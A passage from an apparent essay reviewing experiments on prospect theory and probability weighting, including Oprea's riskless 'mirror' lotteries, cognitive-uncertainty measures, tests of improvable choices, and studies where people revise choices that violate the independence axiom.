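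He considers the median misleading here because it doesn't show which way people err. So many of these people price mirrors exactly right that the median is the correct value, but about 75% of the errors are in the direction prospect theory predicts. In a second short reply to the blog, he says the median is a fine statistic in general, but in these data a small change in how people answer can move it a lot.

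Oprea also disputes that the questions measured confusion. He wrote them to teach the rules. Subjects could try again as often as they liked, received feedback after each mistake and earned nothing for getting an answer right first time, so many probably guessed and let the computer correct them. The share of people who made a mistake fell by more than half between the first and last of the mirror questions that test whether someone has mistaken a mirror for a lottery. Only 10% answered all of these questions as if the mirror were a lottery. The pattern was also stronger among people who made more mistakes, by about as much in lotteries as in mirrors. Someone who only mistook mirrors for lotteries would have had no reason to price lotteries differently from anyone else.

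This is a good answer to the objection that people mistook mirrors for lotteries, and Oprea strengthens it by noting that the pattern appeared among people who priced mirrors before seeing any lotteries. It is a weaker answer to the objection that people were careless. A person who picks a row at random will price the 10% mirror too high nine times out of ten, because nine-tenths of the list lies above $2.50. She will price the 25% mirror too high three times out of four, the 75% mirror too low three times out of four, and the 90% mirror too low nine times out of ten. Over the eight fourfold tasks, a little more than 80% of purely random errors would therefore go in the direction of prospect theory. Oprea's figure is 75%, which is no higher than random errors would produce. Carelessness would also explain why people who made mistakes on the questions showed a stronger pattern in both tasks.

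Oprea largely accepts the mechanism. He replies that he designed his mirrors to detect shortcuts that include vague answers and answers pulled towards the middle of the list, and he wonders whether much of the disagreement is about words. Both sides agree, usefully for an assistant, that a price chosen without much thought is no evidence of what a person wants.

They disagree about how far the finding applies to other experiments. A person who answers at random would price the 10% chance above the 90% chance about half the time. Very roughly, a violation rate of 21% would mean that two people in five answered at random, and a rate of 3% would mean about one in seventeen. If one subject in seventeen answered at random and everyone else were neutral about risk, the average price of a 10% chance of $25 would be about $3.10, a weight of 12%. The rise from 10% to 12% is a small part of the usual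 bend. Tversky and Kahneman also fitted their curve to median prices, and nearly all their students individually showed the fourfold pattern. A few careless students can't account for these results, though a shortcut that nearly everyone uses could.

### Later mirror experiments

Choices between two options avoid the problem with lists. Someone who chooses at random between $2.50 for sure and a 10% chance of $25 will take each half the time, and would do the same if the chance were large, so random answers can't produce a fourfold pattern. Wu ran an experiment of this kind in 2025, and Data Colada gives some of the results. With lotteries, people took more risk when a gain was unlikely than when it was likely, as prospect theory predicts, although only half of them took the 10% gamble. With mirrors, the size of the share made no difference to their choices.

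Ferdinand Vieider had reached the opposite result. In his experiment, which Oprea describes as a follow-up to his own, people made almost the same choices between two options whether these were lotteries or mirrors. Oprea adds that few of Vieider's subjects violated dominance, so general confusion probably doesn't explain the similarity.

Clear instructions seem to make mirror valuations much more accurate. Li, Liu, Niu and Wang repeated Oprea's experiment in 2025 and explained the rules aloud in one study. Over 90% of the mirror valuations were then correct, but the lottery prices still resembled the pattern prospect theory predicts. In a second study without the spoken explanation, 61% of the mirror valuations were correct. If the same error had produced both the mirror and lottery prices, we might expect an explanation that nearly eliminated the error in mirrors to straighten the lottery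 curve too.

Oprea replies to this kind of evidence that he is asking whether the mistakes people make lean towards prospect theory, and whether the people who make them in mirrors show the same pattern in lotteries, not how often people make mistakes in mirrors. He wrote in the original article that presenting mirrors differently might make them easy, and that lotteries might remain hard however they are presented. His own students, who had longer training and five times the stakes, had already shown a larger difference between the two tasks. Their fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and their loss aversion only 54% as strong.

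### Does the same pattern have the same cause?

Suppose that a person pays $13 both for a 5% chance of $100 and for its mirror. Her two prices could come about in several ways:

| Why she pays $13 for the mirror | Why she pays $13 for the lottery | What the lottery is worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| She relies on a rough impression | She relies on the same rough impression | Unknown, but $5 if she is neutral about risk |
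| She thinks it is a lottery | She likes long shots | $13 |
| She relies on a rough impression | She likes long shots | $13 |

Oprea infers that the first row describes most people. In a footnote, he gives two conditions that he thinks are enough to support this inference. First, the pattern must appear in tasks that resemble lotteries but where it can only be a mistake. Second, the people who make that mistake must be the ones who show the pattern in lotteries. The second condition counts against the last row, because if a person's two prices had unrelated causes, the size of one error would not predict the size of the other.

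But a correlation shows why people differ from one another, not why the average person overpays. Everyone might, for example, add $6 to the price of the lottery because they like long shots, while each person also makes her own error, which is the same in both tasks and averages $2. The correlation across people would be perfect, yet three-quarters of the average overpayment would come from taste. The gap between the average prices of lotteries and mirrors would reveal that taste. The 97% figure is therefore important to the case, because it means there was almost no such gap in the main run. Oprea says in his reply that his argument rests on the correlation and not on equal levels. This makes the argument harder to refute, but it also gives up the evidence on how much of the curve is error.

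Another difficulty is that Tversky and Kahneman's students followed the inverse-S curve even when they could see each gamble's expected value. Oprea cites other studies in which this information made little difference to lottery prices. But he expects that it would greatly reduce errors with mirrors, because a mirror's expected value is the correct answer. His explanation is that a person pricing a lottery must still work out how she feels about risk and apply that to the lottery, which is hard enough to make people fall back on shortcuts. He may well be right, but pricing a mirror doesn't involve that task, so people's mistakes with mirrors can't show whether they do it badly.

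Banki and his co-authors tried to separate error from attitude to risk by subtracting each person's error in mirrors from her deviation in lotteries. If she pays $13 for a lottery with an expected value of $5, and $7 for its mirror, her error is $2. The other $6 of her overpayment for the lottery counts as attitude to risk, so the lottery is worth $11 to her. Oprea notes that what remains after the subtraction is small compared with the original pattern across his whole sample. But among people who made no mistakes on the questions, the remainder fits prospect theory.

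The subtraction can go wrong in either direction. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa found in 2019 that people overbid for an object 20 percentage points more often when its value was uncertain than when it was worth the average for sure. If risk makes it harder to think in this way, her error in the lottery is larger than $2, and $11 is too high. If she paid the extra $2 for the mirror because she took it for a lottery, the $2 reflects her taste for long shots, and $11 is too low. Experiments from 2026 tested this kind of inference directly.

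### An error can still be a risk preference

Peter Wakker, who defended rank dependence against Bernheim and Sprenger, disputes Oprea's logic but not his data. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that people misprice riskless things in the way they misprice lotteries. He expects careful experiments to confirm this, though he concedes that Wu's did not. But he denies that such mispricing counts against probability weighting. He argues that an attitude to risk can share its features with the way people treat riskless things and still be an attitude to risk, just as humans share most of their genes with apes and we still call them human.

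According to Wakker, Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that these patterns arise only under risk. They based their 1979 theory on general principles of perception, so they would have expected similar patterns without risk. They also wrote that the departures from expected utility have "normatively unacceptable consequences". On this view, complexity would help to explain the curve, and Wakker thinks Oprea is wrong to suggest that complexity should replace it.

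Much of this dispute comes from different uses of the word "preference". Oprea says in his first footnote that he uses it to mean the ranking of lotteries that matters for a person's welfare. Economists more often use it to mean whatever a person's choices reveal, mistakes included. Wakker argues that the claim that the pattern doesn't express preferences only repeats what Kahneman and Tversky believed if the word has Oprea's meaning, and is false if it has the usual one. Oprea wrote in his first short reply to Data Colada that he isn't proposing to replace prospect theory. He sees his results as evidence in a long-standing disagreement about what the theory describes.

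Wakker and Oprea both regard the bend as a mistake that a person's adviser should not copy, but neither has shown that everyone's bend is a mistake. The 1979 remark concerned a version of the theory that allowed people to prefer a gamble that was worse in every respect, and rank-dependent weights remove that fault. Buchak would reject the assumption that any departure from expected utility is irrational. Mirrors don't test her view, because someone who follows her theory carefully would price every mirror correctly and still weight the chances in a lottery by her risk function.

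Wakker also disagrees with the advice to leave the curve out of welfare analysis. In 2001 he, Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto used prospect theory to correct people's stated preferences by estimating the distortion and then removing it. An assistant that ignored the curve would conclude from the $13 price that its user loved risk, or that the prize meant more to her than it does. The assistant has to estimate the curve before it can remove it. Removing all of it assumes that she wouldn't stand by any part of it, but nobody asked her about that when she priced the boxes of money.

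## Three tests for mistaken choices compared

Comparing lotteries with riskless copies is one of several tests that economists use to find choices that don't reflect what a person wants. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two others, a check on whether people understood their options and a question about how confident they were. Two of the researchers, Bernheim and Sprenger, had also run the experiments on rank dependence. The study applied all three tests to the same kind of risky choice, and the results conflicted on whether people's caution was a mistake.

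### What makes a choice improvable

Bernheim and his co-authors call a choice improvable if an adviser with the same information, full knowledge of what the person wants and a perfect ability to calculate would have chosen differently. The term covers more than mistakes, because someone who picks a gamble by a rule of thumb may be right to save herself the effort of calculating, even though software that spared her that effort could still pick a better gamble for her.

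They divide a decision into three steps. A person first characterizes the problem by working out what her options are and what each could lead to. She then needs a standard for judging which prospects are better. Finally, she optimizes by finding the option that does best by that standard. In the earlier notation, someone whose perceived probability s(p) differs from p has mischaracterized the problem, while her attitude r is part of her standard.

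Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove a person's standard wrong. Critics who say that people give too little weight to their health when they buy sugary drinks usually mean that the buyers don't know or don't think about the risks. If a buyer knows all the risks and still prefers the drink, citing them again doesn't show that the choice is a mistake. By the same reasoning, a researcher can't show that someone who understands the odds and still wants to weight them unevenly has made an error. Researchers can therefore look only for failures to understand the problem or to choose the best option by the person's own standard.

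Economists use such tests to define a welfare-relevant domain, the set of choices they will accept as evidence of what a person wants. They start with all her choices and remove those that fail a test. A choice that passes may still be improvable in ways the test doesn't detect. A test that misses many bad choices can still be useful, because economists can combine it with others. A test that excludes good choices does more harm, because it discards evidence of what the person wants.

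### The choices

The main experiment had 999 American participants, whom the researchers recruited online. Each made 20 choices between two bags of coloured tickets, and one person in five received the outcome of one choice as a bonus. Half of the possible choices were between lotteries, and the others were riskless copies in which every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, written as a formula. For an 80% chance of $30, the choices could look like this:

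| Type of choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery against a sure amount | $25 | 80% chance of $30 |
| Both chances divided by five | 20% chance of $25 | 16% chance of $30 |
| Riskless copy of the first choice | $25 | $(0.8 × 30) |
| Riskless copy of the second choice | $(0.2 × 25) | $(0.2 × 0.8 × 30) |

In the first kind of choice, the lottery offered a 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% chance of $30, and the sure amount was always $1 more or $1 less than the lottery's average payoff. Someone who cared only about average payoffs would take the sure amount half the time. People who take it more often are averse to risk even when little is at stake. The researchers measured the common ratio effect as the fall in the share choosing the safer option when both chances were divided by five.

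Both patterns are related to the weighting curve, but neither determines its shape. A person with linear utility who followed Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve would take the sure amount in six of the ten possible choices that offered one, and the riskier option in all ten of the scaled-down choices. Buchak's cautious person, with r(p) = p², would take the safer option in all twenty, so she would be averse to risk but show no common ratio effect.

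### Did people understand their options?

For each option, participants filled in a table with the chance of drawing each colour and the amount that colour paid. Two-thirds did this just before each choice, and the rest did it after making all their choices. Those who filled in the tables first made errors in 11% of the tables for lotteries.

People with correct tables took the sure amount in 75% of choices, compared with 67% for people with errors. If misreading the lotteries had made people cautious, those with correct tables should have taken it less often. The common ratio effect was also larger among people with correct tables, at 15 percentage points compared with 8. The errors were not mainly due to rushing, since people spent an average of 65 seconds on each incorrect table and 45 on each correct one.

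These results make misreading an unlikely cause of either pattern, but they do not rule out probability insensitivity. The screen showed the number of tickets of each colour, so a person could copy the right figure into the table without a good sense of how likely the event was.

In the riskless copies, one option always paid more, yet people chose the wrong one 11% of the time. The error rate was 3% when their table was correct and 35% when it was incorrect, so the tables were a good guide to error. But they missed about a quarter of the wrong choices, in which people correctly wrote down two fixed sums of money and then chose the smaller.

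Bernheim and colleagues suggest that some of these people didn't trust their own arithmetic. When only one option needed a calculation, 68% of the wrong choices made with correct tables were for the option that needed none. When both needed one, 57% were for the corresponding option, which is not reliably different from half.

Choices between lotteries have no correct answer, but some pairs of choices are hard to defend. A few people preferred an 80% chance of $30 to $25 for sure, yet took the sure money when it was only $23. Such reversals occurred in 6% of the pairs where they were possible, and in three-quarters of those cases both tables were correct. Some of these people may have been nearly indifferent between the options. Even so, choosing between lotteries is harder than choosing between two fixed sums, so the tables probably miss more than a quarter of the improvable lottery choices.

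### Cognitive uncertainty

A person may know that she found a decision hard even if she can't say what mistake she might have made. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, tried to measure this awareness. They define cognitive uncertainty as a person's uncertainty about which decision is best given her own preferences. In their main experiment on risk, 500 people online priced lotteries with prizes of $15 to $25 and chances from 1% to 99%. After each price, they said how certain they were that the lottery's value to them was within 50 cents of that price. Their remaining doubt was the measure of cognitive uncertainty.

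People expressed some doubt about 83% of their prices. The more doubt they expressed, the less their prices responded to the odds, and the more they overpaid for unlikely prizes and underpaid for likely ones, as the inverse-S curve implies. When they reported no doubt, the median price showed almost no probability weighting.

Enke and Graeber explain this with a model like the earlier one of noisy perception, but with the noise in the person's answer. She averages a noisy estimate of the best price for her with a default, the price she would give without thinking. Her average price is then

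λa + (1 − λ)d

where a is the best price, d is the default, and λ falls as the noise increases. If she is neutral about risk, a λ of 0.73 and a default of $35 produce the prices of $13 and $79 in the opening example.

A person may understand a 5% chance perfectly and still be unsure how much it is worth to her. Enke and Graeber acknowledge that their question doesn't distinguish this kind of doubt from doubt caused by a poor grasp of the odds.

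Their averages show more bending than the medians do. On their fitted line, people who were completely certain would offer about $23 for a 5% chance of $100 and $89 for a 95% chance. People with 50% uncertainty would offer about $34 and $70. Much of the flattening is therefore associated with uncertainty, but even certain people's average prices are far from the average payoffs of $5 and $95. Careless answers could contribute to this gap, though the researchers used comprehension and attention checks to screen out more than half of would-be participants.

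Enke and Graeber also made some lotteries harder to evaluate, for example by writing a 10% chance as (7 × 6/2 − 11)%. People became less certain, and their prices responded even less to the odds. As with the number formats in the numeracy studies, this weaker response is hard to call an attitude to risk. But someone who doubts their price for an ordinary lottery has not necessarily made an error.

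### What low confidence means

If low confidence is a sign that a choice could be improved, a pattern caused by error should be weaker among confident people. Bernheim and colleagues had everyone rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100, and counted a rating below 50 as low. To prevent the tables from influencing the ratings, they included only people who filled in their tables at the end.

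People gave low confidence ratings to about 11% of their choices between lotteries. They took the safe option in only 43% of these choices, compared with 78% when they were more confident. The common ratio effect was 19 points when confidence was higher, but reversed to −15 points when it was low. By this test, the people who weren't cautious were the ones making mistakes. But confidence was essentially unrelated to choosing the option with the higher average payoff, so the test doesn't support the idea that people departed from average payoffs by mistake.

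Another explanation is that people who take a gamble feel less confident because they may win nothing. To test this, the researchers ran a follow-up with 600 new participants, who rated eight possible reasons for the choices they felt least sure about. Since people often misunderstand abstract definitions, each reason came with a story about a man called Chris deciding between two social events.

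Four of the eight reasons implied a possible mistake, such as being unsure what the options meant or relying on a shortcut. The other four, such as not knowing what the chosen option would pay or being nearly indifferent, did not. For lotteries, a reason that implied a possible mistake ranked first in only 22% of choices. In 50%, people's top reason, sometimes tied with another, was that they couldn't know what they would get. For the riskless copies, where nobody should have been unsure of the payment, reasons that implied a possible mistake ranked first in 52%. The same rating therefore meant different things in the two kinds of task.

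The way the researchers sorted the reasons is open to question. They didn't count "there is more than one right way to think about what I want" as a sign that a choice could be improved, because an adviser couldn't prove that either way of thinking was better. But a person who gives that reason hasn't settled on an attitude to risk, which is a reason not to treat her choice as endorsed, even if she has made no error.

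### Enke and Graeber's reply

*A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* (Enke and Graeber, 2026) is a reply to an earlier draft of that paper. Enke and Graeber argue that "I can't know what I'll get" is ambiguous. People may mean only that a lottery's outcome is uncertain, or they may mean that this uncertainty makes it hard to tell which option they prefer. In the second case, people have understood the question about confidence correctly.

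Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question that asked which of the two they meant. Not knowing the payment was again the most common reason, given in 49% of the decisions people had any doubt about. When asked the new question in these cases, people answered 74% of the time that not knowing the payment made them unsure which option they preferred. Enke and Graeber also found in a large set of earlier data that people contradicted themselves more often in repeated choices when a lottery's payoff varied more. This supports the idea that risk makes choices harder.

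The 74% is good evidence that many people understood the confidence question, though they had only two possible answers and may have picked the one that sounded more thoughtful. But if having a lottery among the options makes a choice hard, it should do so whichever option a person picks. Bernheim and colleagues estimate that people who took the lottery doubted their choice mainly because of its risk about 50% of the time, compared with 26% for those who took the sure amount. The difference suggests that some doubt was about the payment itself. The 26% fits Enke and Graeber's account, since people who took the sure amount knew exactly what they would get.

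The answers changed only partly when Bernheim and colleagues used Enke and Graeber's wording and comprehension check. Nearly everyone passed the check, which includes an explanation that the question isn't about whether the lottery will pay. But not knowing what the lottery would pay was still the top reason in 45% of the choices people explained, while reasons that implied a possible mistake came top in 38%.

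The two sides nearly agree on the practical question. Enke and Graeber say they never meant cognitive uncertainty to detect mistakes by itself, and admit their earlier work was sometimes imprecise about this. They now suggest that the bend in the curve may be neither a mistake nor a settled preference. A person with imperfect information about her own attitude to risk may be choosing as well as anyone could with what she knows. An assistant with the same information couldn't choose better for her, but it could help her learn what she wants.

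The dispute also leaves much of the 2023 result unchallenged. Bernheim and colleagues asked how confident people were in choosing one of two options, whereas Enke and Graeber asked how precisely people could price a lottery. Worry about the outcome is a less obvious reason for doubt about a price, because a person stating one hasn't just picked a gamble that may pay nothing. The 2026 experiments didn't test whether prices respond less to probability when people are unsure.

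### Does the pattern survive without risk?

Bernheim and colleagues call the comparison with riskless copies pattern matching, and count Oprea's experiment with boxes as an example. At first, their own results looked like his. Among people who filled in their tables at the end, the common ratio effect was 17 points for lotteries and 14 points for the riskless copies. These people also took the sure amount 76% of the time with lotteries and the corresponding option 64% of the time without risk, so both patterns were errors by this test.

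The resemblance weakened when the researchers made it clearer that there was no risk. Filling in the tables before each choice was enough to weaken it. In another experiment, 300 people saw a message in a red box on the screen that the task involved no risk. A separate experiment with 1,200 people used a format like Oprea's, with tickets in place of boxes. Half of them also saw a reminder that each option could pay only one amount.

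| Version | Sure amount chosen: lotteries, then riskless | Common ratio effect: lotteries, then riskless | Riskless choices that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables after all choices | 76%, 64% | 17 points, 14 points | 24% |
| Tables before each choice | 74%, 55% | 15 points, 6 points | 11% |
| Red box | 77%, 56% | 14 points, 8 points | 20% |
| Oprea's format | 78%, 60% | 14 points, 4 points | 31% |
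| Oprea's format with reminder | 76%, 53% | 10 points, 2 points | 27% |

(The last two rows cover only the first set of tasks each person did, because the order of the sets affected the answers.)

Defenders of the pattern test could object that the formulas made the riskless tasks too easy, removing the difficulty that causes errors with lotteries. This may be true of the main experiment, but people made more mistakes in Oprea's format. The reminder reduced the error rate only from 31% to 27%, so most of the difficulty remained, but the errors no longer clearly favoured the safer option.

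The tables also show who was confused. When people had to describe a riskless task before choosing, they described at least one option as risky in 12% of the tables. The common ratio effect was 23 points in those tables and 4 points in the rest. People almost never made the opposite mistake of describing a lottery as riskless.

These results also bear on Oprea's replies to his other critics. In his data, people who made mistakes on the comprehension questions showed a stronger pattern with lotteries too, but in the new data, people who made mistakes were slightly less cautious with lotteries than people who made none, so the mistakes don't simply identify careless people. Bernheim and colleagues corrected mistakes on practice tables, but people who had got the riskless table wrong still described later riskless tasks as risky 27% of the time, compared with 5% for the others.

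### Six explanations for the resemblance

People might make similar choices with and without risk for several reasons, and only some of them would make the choices between lotteries improvable. Bernheim and colleagues compare six:

| Why riskless choices resemble risky ones | Would the risky choices be improvable? | Their reading of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People think the riskless task is a lottery | No | Supported |
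| People misunderstand both tasks in the same way | Yes | Not supported |
| People take the same shortcut in both tasks | Yes | Not supported |
| People avoid arithmetic by treating riskless options as lotteries | No | Possible |
| People make the same calculation errors in both tasks | Yes | Not supported |
| People distrust their arithmetic and avoid options that need it | No | Possible |

A shared misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the resemblance, because caution and the common ratio effect were strongest among people who had described the lotteries correctly. Calculation errors don't explain it either. When people recognised a task as riskless, 88% of their tables had no errors. For the other 12%, the researchers simulated what people would have chosen if they had followed their own wrong sums. The simulated choices were for the safer option 52% of the time and showed a common ratio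 effect of only 1 point, so the errors largely cancelled out.

The evidence against a shared shortcut is weaker, because much of it depends on what people said they did. In the experiment with the red box, 82% reported doing calculations for the riskless tasks and 48% for the lotteries. In Oprea's format, people who reported shortcuts were hardly more cautious with lotteries than people who didn't (78% and 76% took the sure amount). But people who rely on a rough impression without noticing it will say they took no shortcut, so self-reports can't rule out a shared shortcut of that kind. Bernheim and colleagues themselves say pattern matching has the advantage that it might detect errors people are unaware of.

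Two explanations have some support but need more evidence. One is that people treat riskless options like lotteries to avoid calculating. Some people who said that calculating was too much effort showed the risky pattern in riskless tasks, but only in one of two experiments. The other explanation is that people distrust their arithmetic. To test this, the researchers varied which option needed a calculation. When the option in the lottery's position paid more, people chose it 93% of the time if only the other option needed a calculation, but 84% of the time if only the one in the lottery's position did. When the other option paid more, the need to calculate made almost no difference.

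The results are strong evidence that confusion about the riskless tasks produced much of the resemblance, so errors in those tasks are weaker evidence of errors with lotteries. The results don't show that people choose soundly between lotteries, because risk may cause difficulties that a riskless copy can't reproduce.

### What an assistant would learn from each test

Suppose an assistant used each test to decide which of these people's choices to learn from. If it dropped the choices with incorrect tables, it would find people about as cautious as before. If it dropped the choices they felt unsure about, it would find them slightly more cautious and more attached to certainty. If it relied on the pattern test as it was first run, it would discard both patterns and might treat everyone as neutral about risk.

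Combining the tests wouldn't solve this, because the assistant would adopt the errors of the test that discards the most choices. It could reasonably set aside a choice if its user had plainly misread the options. If she had low confidence in her choice, that would be a good reason to ask what she was unsure about. If she mispriced a riskless copy, that would be a reason to check whether she knew it was riskless. Even if she passed all three tests, the assistant still wouldn't know whether she endorsed her choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck come closer to testing this, because they count a violation of an axiom as a mistake only if the person would change her choices once she understood the violation.

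The 2026 working paper examines aversion to small risks and the common ratio effect without estimating a full weighting curve. Its lotteries paid at most $30, and when the alternative was a sure amount, the chance of winning was always at least 10%. The common ratio effect was largest when that chance was high and almost absent when it was low. The findings therefore bear more on why someone would pay only $79 for a 95% chance of $100 than on why she would pay $13 for a 5% chance.

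## Letting people revise their choices

A person who endorses a choice should stand by it once she sees what it conflicts with. In 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais asked Leonard Savage, whose axioms became a standard foundation for expected utility theory, to choose between some imaginary gambles, and Savage's answers broke one of his own axioms. On reflection, Savage reversed a preference and wrote that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable. Experimenters have since shown other people that their choices conflict with a principle, to see whether they would give up the choice or the principle.

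### The arguments for and against

The principle in dispute is the independence axiom. If a person prefers option A to option B, she should still prefer A when each is mixed with the same chance of some third option. The choices in the Allais paradox violate this, which is easiest to see if one of 100 numbered tickets decides the prize:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
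| $1 million for sure | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| The gamble | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| 10% chance of $5 million | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Most people prefer the sure million to the gamble, but prefer the last option to the third. Savage's side argues that she should ignore tickets 12 to 100, because within each pair they pay the same whichever option she takes. The other 11 tickets then offer the same choice in both pairs. Allais's side replies that the 89 tickets matter because they determine whether she can be certain of a fortune. If she can, one losing ticket is a lot to accept, but if she will probably win nothing anyway, she may as well try for the larger prize.

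Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people such arguments in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). In their first experiment, 29 people made the choices, read the argument for the side they hadn't taken, and chose again. Few changed their minds, and violating the axiom remained the most common pattern. In the second experiment, people read both arguments before choosing. They found the one against the axiom more compelling, yet most of them chose as the axiom requires in the Allais problem. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) call these results puzzling in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. People's opinions of a principle may therefore be a poor guide to how they will choose.

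These choices were hypothetical, and 29 people are too few to show much. Experimenters later repeated the first test with 147 people and real payments. Of the 60 who had violated the axiom, 32 followed it after reading Savage's argument. But of the 87 who had followed it, 33 violated it after reading Allais's, so the number of violators hardly changed. The violations were at first split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its opposite, which has no obvious justification, but afterwards 50 of the 61 fitted Allais's pattern. The design of the test explains part of this shift, since nobody read an argument for the opposite pattern. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, regard the result as support for Slovic and Tversky's result.

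### Choosing the principles first

People who read an argument from an experimenter may feel that they ought to agree with it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, avoided this by letting people choose their own principles. They showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, rules drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, a person said whether she wanted it to determine her choices or would rather choose for herself. She then made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had picked to tempt her into breaking the rules. Finally, she saw each conflict between a rule she had selected and her own choices. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

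| Principle | People who selected it | Conflicts | Changed choices | Dropped principle | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Changing an outcome that both options share shouldn't matter | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Never take a lottery that is worse in every respect | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
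| Adding a third option shouldn't reverse a choice between two | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Choose the same way when asked twice | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six | About 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

(The last three columns are shares of conflicts, not of people. In the few remaining cases, people did both or made changes that still broke the rule.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people often regard their violations as mistakes. This conclusion fits the principles in the fourth to sixth rows well, but it fits independence, which rules out uneven weighting of probabilities, less well. Three-quarters of the people who had selected that axiom violated it at least once, and people changed their choices in only about a third of these conflicts.

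One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's questions tested the common ratio effect. People chose between $10 for sure and an 80% chance of $13.50, and then between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50. The online appendix lists 37 conflicts for this question. People left 21 in place, changed their choices in 11 and dropped the axiom in 4.

Even the revisions are hard to interpret. The researchers included the opposite of each principle, such as a rule that if you prefer A to B, you should take the mixture containing B. Only 14% of the students selected this reversed version of independence. In a shorter online experiment with 500 people, 75% selected independence and 25% selected its opposite. But when people's choices conflicted with the rule they had selected, they changed the choices to fit it in 31% of cases, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. Those who selected the opposite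 rule tended to understand the task less well, so their revisions may have had different causes. Still, a person who changes a choice to fit independence may be following whatever rule is on the screen.

If revisions came from clearer thinking, more reflective people should have made more of them. The online experiment included a test of cognitive reflection, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. People with below-average scores changed their choices in 36% of conflicts and dropped independence in 17%. People with above-average scores changed their choices and dropped independence about equally often, in 27% and 30% of conflicts. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that some people use a principle to help them make a difficult choice. Their revisions may reflect how hard the choice was more than what they wanted.

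### What a lasting violation shows

Someone who accepts Buchak's theory would keep her Allais choices and reject the independence axiom. People did this in only 16% of the conflicts. Far more often, they kept both the axiom and the choices that violated it. This need not be confusion, since a person may accept a rule in general and make an exception in a particular case. But they might also have misunderstood the conflict, found the two options about equally good, or wanted to finish the session.

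The conflicts over dominance, the principle that one should never take a lottery that is worse in every respect, suggest that such explanations matter. In one question, lottery B was better than lottery A at every point:

| Lottery | Best prize | Middle prize | Worst prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% chance of $9.75 | 5% chance of $9 | 10% chance of $1.25 |
| B | 90% chance of $9.75 | 5% chance of $1.50 | 5% chance of $1.25 |

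B replaces half of A's chance of $1.25 with an equal chance of $1.50, and A's chance of $9 with an equal chance of $9.75. Both Buchak's theory and expected utility theory rule out choosing A, and it is hard to think of a reason to want it. Yet of the 59 people who had selected the dominance principle and then chosen A, 27 left the conflict in place and 11 dropped the principle. Across all the dominance questions, people left the conflict in place about as often as they did for independence, and dropped the principle slightly more often. If people keep choices like these, the fact that they also keep violations of independence is weak evidence that they endorse those violations.

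Tiredness may explain some of the conflicts that people left unresolved. They did so in 31% of cases at the first opportunity to revise and in 40% at the last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version that charged people $1 for choosing without a rule, the share rose from 33% to 65%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Some people seem to violate independence even when they understand it well. Benjamin and his co-authors cite a 2017 experiment in which Eli trained people to understand three rules: independence, a rule based on Allais's argument, and a rule that recommends the opposite of Allais's pattern. Among the people who understood all three, the largest group chose as Allais would. This is better evidence than a refusal to revise that people endorse their choices, because they are less likely to have misunderstood independence.

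### Reconsidering retirement investments

Independence is hard to grasp, so Benjamin and his co-authors divided it into six simpler principles and asked people to judge those. Each requires a person to choose the same way when the same decision appears in two different forms. For example, she should make the same choice whether the screen shows a gamble in two stages or only the overall chance of each outcome. Together with transitivity (the principle about A, B and C in the table above) and two technical assumptions, the six principles imply expected utility theory.

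The participants, 596 Cornell students, made imaginary investments for retirement. In one set of choices, a student might choose between $100,000 a year for sure and an even chance of $150,000 or $72,000. After making all the choices, she saw pairs of choices in which she had chosen differently and said whether that made sense. If she thought it didn't, she could change either choice. Of the students the researchers invited back two to four weeks later, 237 returned and repeated the whole procedure.

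At the start, these 237 students gave inconsistent answers in 22.4% of the pairs where inconsistency was possible. By the end of the second session, the share was 8.4%. The number of circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell even further. Students improved on all but one of the six principles. The exception was the principle that a later choice shouldn't depend on whether the person has already turned down a safe option, which students violated about 14% of the time both before and after. About as many students became more cautious after turning down the safe option as became bolder, although one theory predicts that they would become bolder.

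The researchers also estimated the students' relative risk aversion, which measures caution about large sums. A value of zero means caring only about the average payoff, and the typical estimate at the start was about 0.67. A student with that value would consider the even chance of $150,000 or $72,000 as good as a sure $106,000, which is $5,000 less than the gamble's average payoff. After the students reconsidered their choices, this estimate did not clearly change, but the variance of the random error in their answers fell by about 70%.

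But the students took the riskier option slightly more often as they revised. Benjamin and his co-authors reconcile the two results by suggesting that most students were fairly tolerant of risk all along and had chosen some of the safe options by mistake. If so, an assistant that took the original safe choices at face value would have been too careful with their money. This explanation depends on a model that assumes expected utility theory. If a student deliberately weighted probabilities unevenly, the model would treat her weighting as error or as an attitude to larger sums, so the estimate can't show whether reconsidering led anyone to weight probabilities more evenly.

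The fall in inconsistency is nonetheless evidence against endorsed risk weighting, because someone who weights probabilities unevenly has to reject at least one of the principles. A defender of Buchak could reply that the students considered only one step at a time. A student might find each step harmless but object if she saw that together they forbid any special concern for certainty. The students were never asked whether they accepted that conclusion.

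### Long shots remain untested

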